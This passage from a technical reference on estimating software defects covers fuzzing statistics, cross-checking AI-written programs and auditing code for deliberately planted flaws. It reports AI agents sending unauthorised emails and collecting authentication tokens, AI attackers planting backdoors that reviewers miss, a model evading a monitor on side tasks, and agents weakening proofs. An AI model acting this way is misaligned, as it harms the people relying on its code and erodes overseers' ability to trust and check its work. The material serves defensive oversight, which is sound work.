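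Replaying recorded traffic comes closest to meeting this condition. A suite of 3,000 tests written by an AI model doesn't meet it, because the model chose the cases. Near-copies also break independence, so 3,000 variations on 30 situations may provide little more evidence than 30 tests. The bound also doesn't cover attacks, because attackers choose their inputs.

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the check catches every wrong output. If it catches only a fraction *c*, the bound becomes 3/(*cn*). In Hamidi and colleagues' study, AI-written tests rejected about one in twenty of the faults they triggered, although those faults were unusually hard. At that rate, 3,000 passes would put θ below 2% instead of 0.1%.

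### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue that the most demanding reliability requirements are often impossible to demonstrate. The requirements that prompted the paper included failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ per hour for some safety-critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy or 342 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

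A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. If every value of θ is equally plausible before testing, then after *n* passes the chance of a further *m* passes is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After a long run without failures, the chance of another equally long one is only about 50%. A 99% chance of a year without failures requires about 99 failure-free years first. Someone who already has good reasons to expect a low θ, such as a proof of part of the program, can conclude more, but most of that confidence comes from the proof. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

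Running enough tests is easier for programs that process separate inputs quickly. In an experiment described below, a fuzzer ran an image library on 973 million inputs in a week, so three billion would have taken about three weeks. But those inputs did not come from users, and the fuzzer could recognise only crashes and memory errors.

### Behaviours seen only once

The zero-failure bound records only whether each test passed. A testing tool can also record what the program did, for instance which path it took through its code, and this helps estimate how much the program can do that no test has shown. Let *f*₁ be the number of behaviours that exactly one of *n* inputs produced. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input produces a new behaviour, called the discovery probability, is

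*f*₁ / *n*.

According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented such estimators while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. The formula works because any of the *n* inputs could have come last. The last input shows something new only if no other input produced the same behaviour, which is true of *f*₁ of the *n* inputs.

The algebra agrees. If behaviour *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the expected discovery probability after *n* inputs is

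Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ,

while the expected value of *f*₁/*n* is

Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1).

The second is the expected discovery probability after *n* − 1 inputs, which is almost the same for large *n*. The argument requires no assumptions about how many behaviours exist or how their probabilities vary. A million extremely rare behaviours would add a million to the total number but very little to either sum, so an overseer can estimate the discovery probability well even when the total is impossible to determine.

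Suppose a tester runs 100,000 random inputs and sees 12 behaviours exactly once each. The estimated discovery probability is 12/100,000 = 0.00012, or about one new behaviour per 8,300 inputs. The typical error due to chance is at least √12/100,000, which is 29% of the estimate.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this and other ecological estimators to software by treating each input as an animal and each behaviour as a species. In one example, the fuzzer AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and Böhme counted each path through the code as a species:

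| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Inputs per new path, by Good-Turing | 142,000 | 1.3 million |
| Total number of paths, by Chao's estimator | about 6,400 | about 5,200 |

In the second 12 hours, AFL found about 150 new paths, or one per 400,000 inputs. This rate lies between the two Good-Turing estimates. The estimated totals were less reliable. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the total estimated after 24 hours. Böhme also ran the fuzzer ten times on each of six programs. The discovery probabilities differed by three orders of magnitude between programs, but by no more than one between runs of the same program.

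### From new behaviours to unseen errors

The discovery probability can also serve as an upper bound on the chance of an error. Suppose two inputs count as the same behaviour only if they take the same path and both pass or both fail. If no input has failed so far, any failure will be a new behaviour, so the next input is at most as likely to fail as it is to show a new behaviour. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, notes that this bound covers only errors that the checking tool can recognise. The bound also applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate, at the frequencies with which it generates them.

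Under these conditions, however, the zero-failure bound is usually tighter. It is lower than the discovery probability whenever more than three behaviours have appeared exactly once. With 100,000 inputs and no failures, the bound is 0.00003, a quarter of the discovery probability of 0.00012.

The discovery probability is more useful when no tool can judge the outputs. Suppose the 100,000 inputs produced 900 behaviours, and a person checks one output of each and finds all 900 correct. If inputs with the same behaviour are always right or wrong together, the chance that the next output is wrong is at most about 0.00012, and showing this took 900 checks instead of 100,000. But inputs that follow the same path don't always meet this condition. In the earlier shipping example, the faulty code charges shipping on a $30 order and a $50 order by the same path, and only the second charge is wrong,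 so a person who checked only the $30 order would miss the fault.

Rushby made a broader objection in 1992, that software may behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs, whereas engineers can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour varies smoothly between them. Böhme replies that the newer statistics do not assume smoothness, and that typical programs do not resemble the counterexamples people construct. The first reply is correct for the average over random inputs, but it gives no assurance about any particular untested input.

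The formula's estimate can also be far too high when one input counts towards many behaviours, as can happen when each block of code is treated as a behaviour. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program whose hundredth input enters a long, unexplored branch. The number of blocks seen once jumps to 1,021, so *f*₁/*n* becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one block that no other input reached. Three of the hundred inputs did so, which gives an estimate of 0.03.

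On eight real programs, the correction cut the median absolute error to about a fifth. In one run on the font library FreeType, 425 blocks had appeared once after 24 hours, but they came from only 59 groups of blocks that appeared together. In the next batch of the same size, 58 inputs reached new code. The corrected figure is still a loose upper limit on the chance of a bug. In four programs with known crashes, it averaged roughly 40 to 350 times the chance of triggering a crash not yet found. A tester who relies on it will tend to test for longer than necessary.

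### Fuzzers that adapt to what they find

When a fuzzer adapts its inputs to earlier results, the error is more dangerous because the estimated chance of failure is too low. AFL saves any input that reaches new code and generates later inputs by varying the saved ones. This changes the probabilities *p*ᵢ during the test, but the zero-failure bound and Good-Turing both assume that they stay fixed.

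Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs and seen ten behaviours exactly once each. The estimated probability that the next input shows a new behaviour is 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001. The fuzzer then finds an input that passes a file-format check and starts varying it, and one input in 100 now shows something new. After another thousand inputs, about 20 behaviours have appeared once, so the estimate is 20/1,001,000, or about 0.00002. The true probability is 0.01, which is 500 times higher. The estimate is too low because most of its denominator comes from the million earlier inputs, which hardly tested the newly reached code.

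Böhme recognised this problem in *STADS* but found that errors in the estimated number of paths shrank as testing continued. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, however, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk, so a tester who stops when the estimate reaches a target may have needed to test orders of magnitude longer. They also argue that nobody can estimate the chance of an error directly in an adaptive campaign, which is a reason to use the discovery probability there even though it is loose.

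They proposed two new kinds of estimator, which Lee and Böhme later tested in 24-hour campaigns. The first considers only behaviours seen since the fuzzer last saved an input. It underestimated by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and about 2,600 on average. The second estimates separately for each saved input and averages the results according to how often the fuzzer uses each one. It overestimated by a factor of about 70 on average, or 33 with Lee and Böhme's correction, partly because saved inputs that the fuzzer has not yet tried receive a very high estimate by default. An overseer choosing between them should prefer the second, since overstating the risk only wastes testing time.

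AI agents that hunt for bugs also choose each test based on earlier results. A tester can avoid the resulting bias by letting the fuzzer or agent explore first, then keeping the input generator unchanged while drawing a new random sample from it. The formulas are valid only for that new sample.

### Disagreement between programs for the same task

Testers can easily recognise a crash, but they can miss a wrong total on an invoice because they often have no reference answer to compare it with. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) address this problem by having an AI model write several programs for the same task and running them on the same inputs. If two programs give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong.

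Let Π be a program that the model writes for the task, *X* a random input and *f* the correct function, which nobody needs to know. The model's error on the task is

*E* = P(Π(*X*) ≠ *f*(*X*)).

Its incoherence is the chance that two independently written programs disagree:

*I* = P(Π₁(*X*) ≠ Π₂(*X*)).

They can disagree only if the first is wrong, which has probability *E*, or the second is, which also has probability *E*. Therefore *I* ≤ 2*E*, or

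*E* ≥ *I* / 2.

Suppose seven of ten programs charge shipping on a $50 order and three do not. Two programs picked at random, with repeats allowed, disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. The average error on that input is therefore at least half that, or 21%. The true figure is 30% if the majority is right and 70% if it is wrong. The bound holds in both cases, but it can't be used to tell which programs are faulty.

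If all ten programs charge shipping on that order, the incoherence is zero. The formula then gives only *E* ≥ 0, which is true whether all ten are right or all ten share one mistake. Running more inputs cannot reveal a shared mistake, because the programs will agree on every input where they make it. If 3,000 independent comparisons show no disagreement, the zero-failure bound puts *I* below about 0.1%, but this sets no upper limit on *E*. Valentin and colleagues describe this kind of test as a way to certify that a model writes correct programs, but a lower bound on the error does not support that.

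They tested the method with 16 models, now several generations old, on short Python tasks from two benchmarks, 164 from HumanEval and 426 from MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 inputs made by varying the benchmark's own inputs. They used the benchmarks' reference solutions only to check the results. Among tasks with at least one observed error, the programs showed some disagreement on 66% in HumanEval and 69% in MBPP. On tasks where no programs disagreed, the average error was still 5% for HumanEval and 19% for MBPP, compared with 11% and 30% over all tasks.

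Writing more programs raised the detection rate more than running more inputs. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the rate was 40% with two programs, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty, while the cost rose from under $2 to $44. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised the rate only from 68% to 74%. Changing the randomness of the model's output from low to high raised the rate from 54% to 81%, because the programs then differed more.

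Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, an extended version of the paper, also report results for each model. Three of them on HumanEval show how much shared mistakes matter:

| Model | Average error | Lower bound, *I*/2 | Faulty tasks detected | Average error when all programs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 9.8% | 92% | 2.6% |
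| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 2.4% | 70% | 4.6% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 0.3% | 30% | 6.0% |

Claude 4 Opus made the fewest errors of the three models, but when it did err, its ten programs usually agreed, so their agreement was almost no evidence that they were correct. The cause is its consistency more than its ability, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar average error of 7.6% but a detection rate of 72%. Ranking the models by incoherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them with the reference solutions, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. However, as with mutation scores, a measure that ranks models well can still be unreliable for a single task.

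An overseer could compare programs from two different models. By the same argument, their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates. The comparison would reveal mistakes that only one model makes but miss those common to both, and the reviews in PROBE suggest that models share many blind spots.

Valentin and colleagues report no false positives, which the inequality guarantees if each input has exactly one correct output. A vague task description can break that condition. For example, if a task asks for a list of customers without specifying the order, two correct programs may return different lists. The difference is still useful because it shows the overseer that the description needs clarifying, but *I*/2 no longer bounds the error. Outputs are also harder to compare for larger changes. Ten versions of a 3,000-line payment change may store data differently or expose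 different functions, so the overseer would have to specify the interface in advance and compare only the results that the specification determines.

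## When the flaw was planted on purpose

All the methods so far treat defects as accidents. Some accidental defects are harder to find than others, but nobody designed them to get past a particular reviewer or test. Someone who plants a flaw chooses what it does, where it sits and what triggers it. Those choices can break the main assumption of every method, often without visibly changing the estimate.

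The best-known human precedent is the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an attacker spent more than two years on the attack, first making honest contributions to the project and then adding the backdoor, which reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions in 2024. An engineer found it by chance while investigating slow logins it had caused, not by reviewing the attacker's changes.

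### How a deliberate author breaks each assumption

A flaw that no reviewer can find appears on none of their lists, so it doesn't change the capture-recapture estimate. For the module in the earlier example, the formula gives 15 missed defects whether the author planted no such flaws or fifty.

Seeding code with ordinary mistakes measures only a reviewer's recall on ordinary mistakes. A reviewer who finds 39 of 40 seeded mistakes may still have almost no chance of finding a flaw that somebody designed to get past that reviewer.

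Mutants resemble accidental mistakes, and the competent programmer hypothesis behind them does not cover sabotage. A saboteur may add behaviour that no small change to a correct program would produce, and tests can kill every mutant of the remaining code without ever triggering that behaviour. The list of surviving mutants is more useful here than the mutation score. If no test triggers the flaw, mutants of the code that carries it out will also survive, which gives a reviewer a reason to read that code. Survivors are only a lead, because harmless code for handling rare errors leaves them too.

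Growth curves are built from observed failures, so a flaw that stays inactive adds no point to the curve. A project's monthly count of findings can fall to zero while the flaw remains.

Random testing will almost certainly miss a planted flaw that only a specific input triggers. If the trigger is one value of an eight-byte field, three billion random tests have less than one chance in a billion of including it. If they all pass, the zero-failure bound puts the chance of failure below one in a billion, which is correct for ordinary use. But anyone who knows the value can make the program fail every time. Comparing several programs written for the same task on random inputs also misses the flaw, because the inputs almost certainly won't include the value that makes their outputs differ.

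An author's clean record is also weak evidence. Suppose a contributor has made 600 changes, and thorough checks found every one of them honest. The zero-failure bound would put the chance of a planted flaw in the next change below 0.5%, provided that the same process produces that change as produced the others. That condition fails if the author can choose when to start planting flaws. The xz attacker's early contributions would have built up this kind of record.

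### Auditing changes at random

For planted flaws, the overseer can estimate the share of an author's changes that contain one and the probability that a particular piece of code does. The number of residual defects is the wrong quantity to estimate here, because a single planted flaw may be enough to do the intended harm.

For the share, the overseer needs a source of randomness that the author can't influence. The overseer cannot randomise where the flaws are, but can randomise which changes receive a deep audit. Suppose a share φ of an agent's changes contain a planted flaw, and a deep audit detects such a flaw with probability *d*. An audit of a randomly chosen change then exposes a flaw with probability φ*d*. If *n* audits find nothing, the zero-failure bound applies to φ*d*. Dividing it by *d* gives, with 95% confidence,

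φ < (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) / *d* ≈ 3 / (*nd*).

With 300 clean audits, the bound depends on *d* as follows:

| Detection probability *d* | Upper bound on the flawed share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.9% |
| 0.01 | 99% |

In the last row, the overseer has learned almost nothing from 300 audits. Making up for weak audits also takes many more of them. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 600 audits at *d* = 0.5 and about 3,000 at *d* = 0.1.

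The overseer should draw the sample only after the author has finished the changes, so that the author cannot behave well on just the changes that will be audited. Each audit must also be as thorough as the ones used to measure *d*. If auditors need to read several related changes together, the overseer should sample batches of changes, and *n* is then the number of batches sampled.

If the agent made 10,000 changes, even a 2% bound on the flawed share allows 200 flawed changes. An agent that planted only one flaw would almost certainly escape, because the 300 audits have a 3% chance of including that change and, with *d* = 0.5, a 1.5% chance of exposing the flaw. The chance of exposing at least one flaw is 14% with ten flawed changes and 95% with 200. Random audits are therefore likely to catch an agent only if it plants many flaws.

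An overseer can improve the odds of catching a planted flaw by auditing the most sensitive code separately. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 changes affect logins or payments. Auditing all 200 raises the chance of exposing a single flaw there from 1.5% to 50%. That leaves 100 random audits for the other 9,800 changes, so the upper bound on the share of those changes that are flawed rises from 2% to about 6%.

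### Updating the probability of a planted flaw

For a component that has had a full audit, the overseer can use the Bayesian formula from the start of this reference, with *d* as the probability that the audit exposes a flaw. If the probability of a planted flaw is 1% beforehand and *d* = 0.6, a clean audit lowers it to

0.01 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.01 × 0.6) = 0.4%.

The prior matters as much as the audit. If the prior probability of a planted flaw is 10%, the same clean audit lowers it to 4.3%. An overseer also has to consider the number of components, because a firm with 500 components, each with a 0.4% chance of containing a planted flaw, should expect two to contain one.

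A second clean audit with *d* = 0.6 would lower the probability from 0.4% to 0.16%, but only if the second auditor's misses are independent of the first's. If both auditors miss the same flaws, the probability stays at 0.4%.

### Where the detection probability comes from

Audits that find no flaws cannot be used to estimate the detection rate, *d*. In *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, Gadrich and Katriel (2017) explain that, for manufactured items, dividing the observed defect rate by the inspector's detection rate gives the corrected defect rate. But when the detection rate is unknown, one inspector's counts are not enough to separate it from the true defect rate.

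They also show that two independent inspectors can solve the problem, even if nobody matches their findings. The inspectors' counts rise and fall together only because some items have more defects than others. The estimated number of defects per item is the product of the two average counts divided by the covariance of the counts, which measures how strongly they vary together. With averages of 4 and 7 and a covariance of 2.8, the estimate is 28/2.8 = 10. But if both inspectors find nothing, as is usual with planted flaws, the averages and the covariance are all zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

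The overseer therefore has to measure *d* separately, by having testers plant flaws in a copy of the code, as in defect seeding, but try to make them hard to find. Suppose the auditors detect 90% of ordinary slips but only 10% of flaws designed to escape them. After 300 clean audits, an overseer who uses the 90% figure will report that the flawed share is below 1.1%, when the correct bound is 9.9%. After a clean audit of one component with a 1% prior probability of being flawed, the same overseer will report a probability of 0.1% instead of 0.9%.

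Even the auditors' average catch rate on the testers' hard flaws may overstate their chance of catching a real saboteur's flaw. A real saboteur submits the flaw it thinks is most likely to survive, rather than a random one, so the auditors' record against the testers' best flaws is a better guide than their overall record.

The estimate of *d* also has sampling error. If the auditors find 24 of the testers' 40 flaws, the estimate is 0.6, but the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound, an exact limit for a proportion, is about 0.46. The overseer should use the lower figure, which raises the probability after a clean audit from 0.4% to 0.54%.

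*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to false alarms, though for backdoors in AI models' weights rather than in code. The researcher decided in advance that the AI reviewer had to flag at least 75% of the backdoored updates and at most 9 of 320 clean ones, which would put its false alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence. A different AI model proposed some of the backdoors, so the test did not depend only on ones the researcher had thought of. Someone overseeing AI-written code could take both precautions.

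None of this gives a value of *d* for an author more capable than the testers, because the testers can plant only flaws they can devise. For such an author, *d* remains an assumption, much like the one about unseen defects in capture-recapture, and the honest way to present the result is a table of bounds for several values of *d*.

### Measured detection rates

Few studies have measured how well people detect planted flaws. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024), five Python developers detected 65% of backdoored programs when they could see all the code, taking 15.4 minutes on average.

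Reviewers may detect flaws at a different rate when they expect one. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a study of both conditions. Fourteen machine learning practitioners spent 15 minutes comparing clean and backdoored scripts without any warning. They then learned that a backdoor might be present and had five more minutes to look. The researchers treat the results as qualitative evidence because so few people took part.

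CyberDual is a much larger test of AI reviewers. Six AI models acted as attackers and planted exploitable memory errors in 14 widely used C and C++ libraries. Each attacker also had to write a program that exploited its flaw, and the attack was valid only if this exploit crashed the altered code but not the clean version. Three AI reviewers, which did not see the exploit, then examined the changes and repaired any defects they found. Their instructions said that most changes were safe. The researchers then ran the exploit on the repaired code, so flagging a change as suspicious was not enough to score.

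The attackers worked in three settings. In two of them they submitted a single change, either with only a description of the task or with the project's real fix to consult. In the third they worked within a stretch of 50 to 199 real commits, all of which the reviewer had to examine. The table gives the share of valid attacks that still worked after review:

| Setting | Valid attacks | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol | Past all three |
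|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single change, task description only | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% | 0 |
| Single change, real fix available | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 |
| Stretch of project history | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 |
| All | 1,088 | 14.3% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 28 |

Overall, the reviewers caught between 85% and 91% of the attacks, but Sonnet 5's miss rate was ten times as high in the third setting as in the first. An overseer who measured *d* on isolated changes and applied it to a long history would understate the remaining probability of a flaw by a factor of about ten. Part of the gap in miss rates arose because the settings used different tasks. In a controlled comparison on 143 attacks, Sonnet 5 caught 90% when it saw only the edited commits and the commits that depended on them, and 80% when it had to read the whole history.

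Detection also depends on which attacker planted the flaw. In the third setting, Sonnet 5's review missed 37% of the valid attacks by GLM 5.3, a model with openly available weights, when GLM ran in the Claude Code agent software. For the other attackers, it missed between 14% and 28%. A single value of *d* for "AI sabotage" would hide this difference.

Because the total number of attacks is known, capture-recapture can be tested on them. GPT-6-Sol caught about 106 of the 154 attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, Sonnet 5 caught about 52 of the 100 that GPT-6-Sol missed, and both caught roughly 880. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives an estimate of 106 × 52/880, or about six, for the number both missed, but the true number was about 48.

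A second reviewer still helps, but less than it would if the reviewers' misses were independent. With a 1% prior probability of an attack, a clean review by Sonnet 5 would lower the probability to about 0.14%, and a further clean review by GPT-6-Sol would lower it to about 0.04%. If their misses were independent, the second review would lower it to about 0.01%. All three reviewers missed the same 28 attacks, compared with about four expected if their misses were independent within each setting.

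A reviewer can miss an attack by approving it, or by rejecting the change but repairing the wrong code. The two Claude reviewers mostly approved the attacks they missed. GPT-6-Sol missed 100 attacks, approving 21 and repairing the wrong code in the other 79. A team that discarded every rejected change would therefore have let in only about 2% of the attacks against GPT-6-Sol. But GPT-6-Sol may reject a lot of changes in general. Yang, Lee and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers rejected honest changes, and in about nine out of ten of the wrong repairs, GPT-6-Sol never named the planted code in its report.

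Some misses look avoidable. In the third setting, Sonnet 5 opened none of the planted lines in 38% of the reviews where it missed the attack, and GPT-6-Sol opened none in 36%. Across all settings, Sonnet 5 wrote no test input of its own in 60% of its misses, compared with 27% of its catches. This difference does not prove that writing tests improves detection, because a reviewer is more likely to test code it already suspects. Yang, Lee and colleagues recommend requiring reviewers to open the code and write their own test inputs, but have not tested whether this would raise the detection rate.

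How an overseer combines several readings also matters. In one experiment in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), an AI guard rates each backdoored program five times, and the majority decides. Suppose the guard has a 20% chance of noticing a certain flaw on each reading. If the readings are independent, a majority of five will flag the flaw only 6% of the time, while a rule that acts on any single alarm will flag it 67% of the time. Majority voting reduces false alarms but makes hard-to-notice flaws more likely to be missed.

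*The End of Code Review* (2026) recommends requiring several AI reviewers to agree before a change is approved, so any one of them can block it. It also warns that a model family may have the same blind spots when reviewing code as when writing it, so the reviewers should include models from families other than the one that wrote the code.

CyberDual covers only memory errors, which usually show up as crashes. Logic bugs, which break the implicit rules for how a program should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). An example would be a planted rule that sends some refunds to the wrong account. The rates in the table are therefore weak evidence about logic bugs.

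Another test set, *PRWeaver* (2026), presents 208 malicious changes for review in 832 matched versions. Its makers confirmed the changes by running them. With several versions of one attack, researchers can vary what the auditor sees while keeping the flaw the same. That makes it easier to tell whether a low detection rate comes from the flaw itself or from the material around it.

### Whether models plant flaws unprompted

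CyberDual tested what models do when told to attack. Most complied, though Sonnet 5 refused 22% of its opportunities and Opus 4.8 refused 15%. Every other attacker refused fewer than 5%. These figures are relevant if a person might instruct an agent to sabotage a project, but they don't measure how often an agent would plant a flaw on its own initiative.

Anthropic's risk reports on its own models provide some evidence about deliberately planted flaws. A 2025 pilot report considered nine ways a model might commit sabotage, including code backdoors that would help future misaligned models. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

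Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 called the overall risk "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. The report said models might insert and exploit security vulnerabilities if developers or governments relied on them to write large amounts of critical code. It also described unrequested behaviour by Opus 4.6, which in rare cases sent unauthorised emails to complete a task and, in internal use, aggressively collected authentication tokens. These actions look like overzealous efforts to complete the assigned task, not attempts to hide a flaw.

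METR, which had access to an unredacted version of that report, found the evidence generally clear but identified places where further analysis would help (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR (2026) also reviewed a revised version from March, which gave an outside reviewer a second chance to catch mistakes in the argument.

The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) states its finding in a heading, "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". Anthropic supports this finding with experience from earlier models, the incentives that training creates, the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned models even for research, and the results of alignment tests before release.

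An overseer can reasonably cite this as grounds for a low prior, but can't get a specific number from it. The pilot report defined sabotage risk by its contribution to later catastrophes, and one harmful flaw in a company's payment system can be far less serious than that. The prior also has to include the chance that a person told the agent to plant the flaw, which a judgement about the model's own goals leaves out.

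VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 completed suspicious side tasks without alerting an automated monitor 18% of the time in one of Anthropic's tests, and that Anthropic took this to mean that a model with real hidden goals would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". This is plausible for a model that tries repeatedly. If attempts were independent, three would all succeed unnoticed only 0.6% of the time. But a saboteur who needs only one flaw has to succeed only once, and an 18% chance of that is not small. The figure also doesn't imply that *d* = 0.82, because the other attempts may include some in which the model failed at the task without being noticed.

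These assessments go out of date quickly. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July, a gap that now seems long given the pace of development. An overseer who bases a prior on such a report has to reconsider that prior whenever the agent switches to a new model.

### Proofs in place of estimates

For some properties, an overseer can avoid estimation by requiring a machine-checked proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. A small, separately verified program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, even if the model produces nonsense along the way or is dishonest.

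*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) shows that this is now practical for existing software. Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), the proofs run to a billion lines. A proof checker verifies them, so nobody has to read them.

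According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small programs that feed inputs to the libraries for fuzzing. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

A proof is stronger than testing because it covers every input, whereas three billion random tests would almost certainly miss one chosen value of an eight-byte field. Most of the planted flaws in CyberDual would violate a property of this kind, so an attacker could not get them past a proof that covered the affected code. For that property and that code, the overseer needs no estimate of *d* and no prior.

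The guarantee covers only what somebody specified, because a property has to be stated before it can be verified (Wayne, 2026, *What TLA+ can and can't check*). The proofs do not cover library functions that the 239 programs never call, and a library that returns a wrong answer without crashing still satisfies them. In the payment system, code that sends a refund to the wrong account could exit normally every time.

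*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) identifies two further gaps, which matter most when an AI writes everything. The first is between the program and its mathematical model. If an AI reads the code and writes a separate model of it, the proof applies to the model, which may leave out an error path in the code. In one benchmark the paper cites, models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the real code. Anthropic and Theorem narrowed this gap by proving properties of the compiled programs, although they still had to model the processor and operating system.

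The second gap is between the specification and what people want. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI had to formalise the false claim that 3^*x* = 5 implies 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the premise could never hold. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable and the checker correctly accepted it.

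That was an accident, but an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem, and a deliberate saboteur has a stronger one. Whoever writes the code should therefore not write its specification. Somebody also has to review the specification, and that review has its own probability of catching a flaw. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that AI models had written.

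A specification is usually much shorter than the code and its proof, so it is more realistic for people to review it closely. An overseer can also evaluate the specification the way mutation testing evaluates a test suite, by making faulty versions of the program and checking whether the specification rules each one out. As with auditors, the result is informative about sabotage only if some of those versions come from testers who tried to get a harmful program past the specification.
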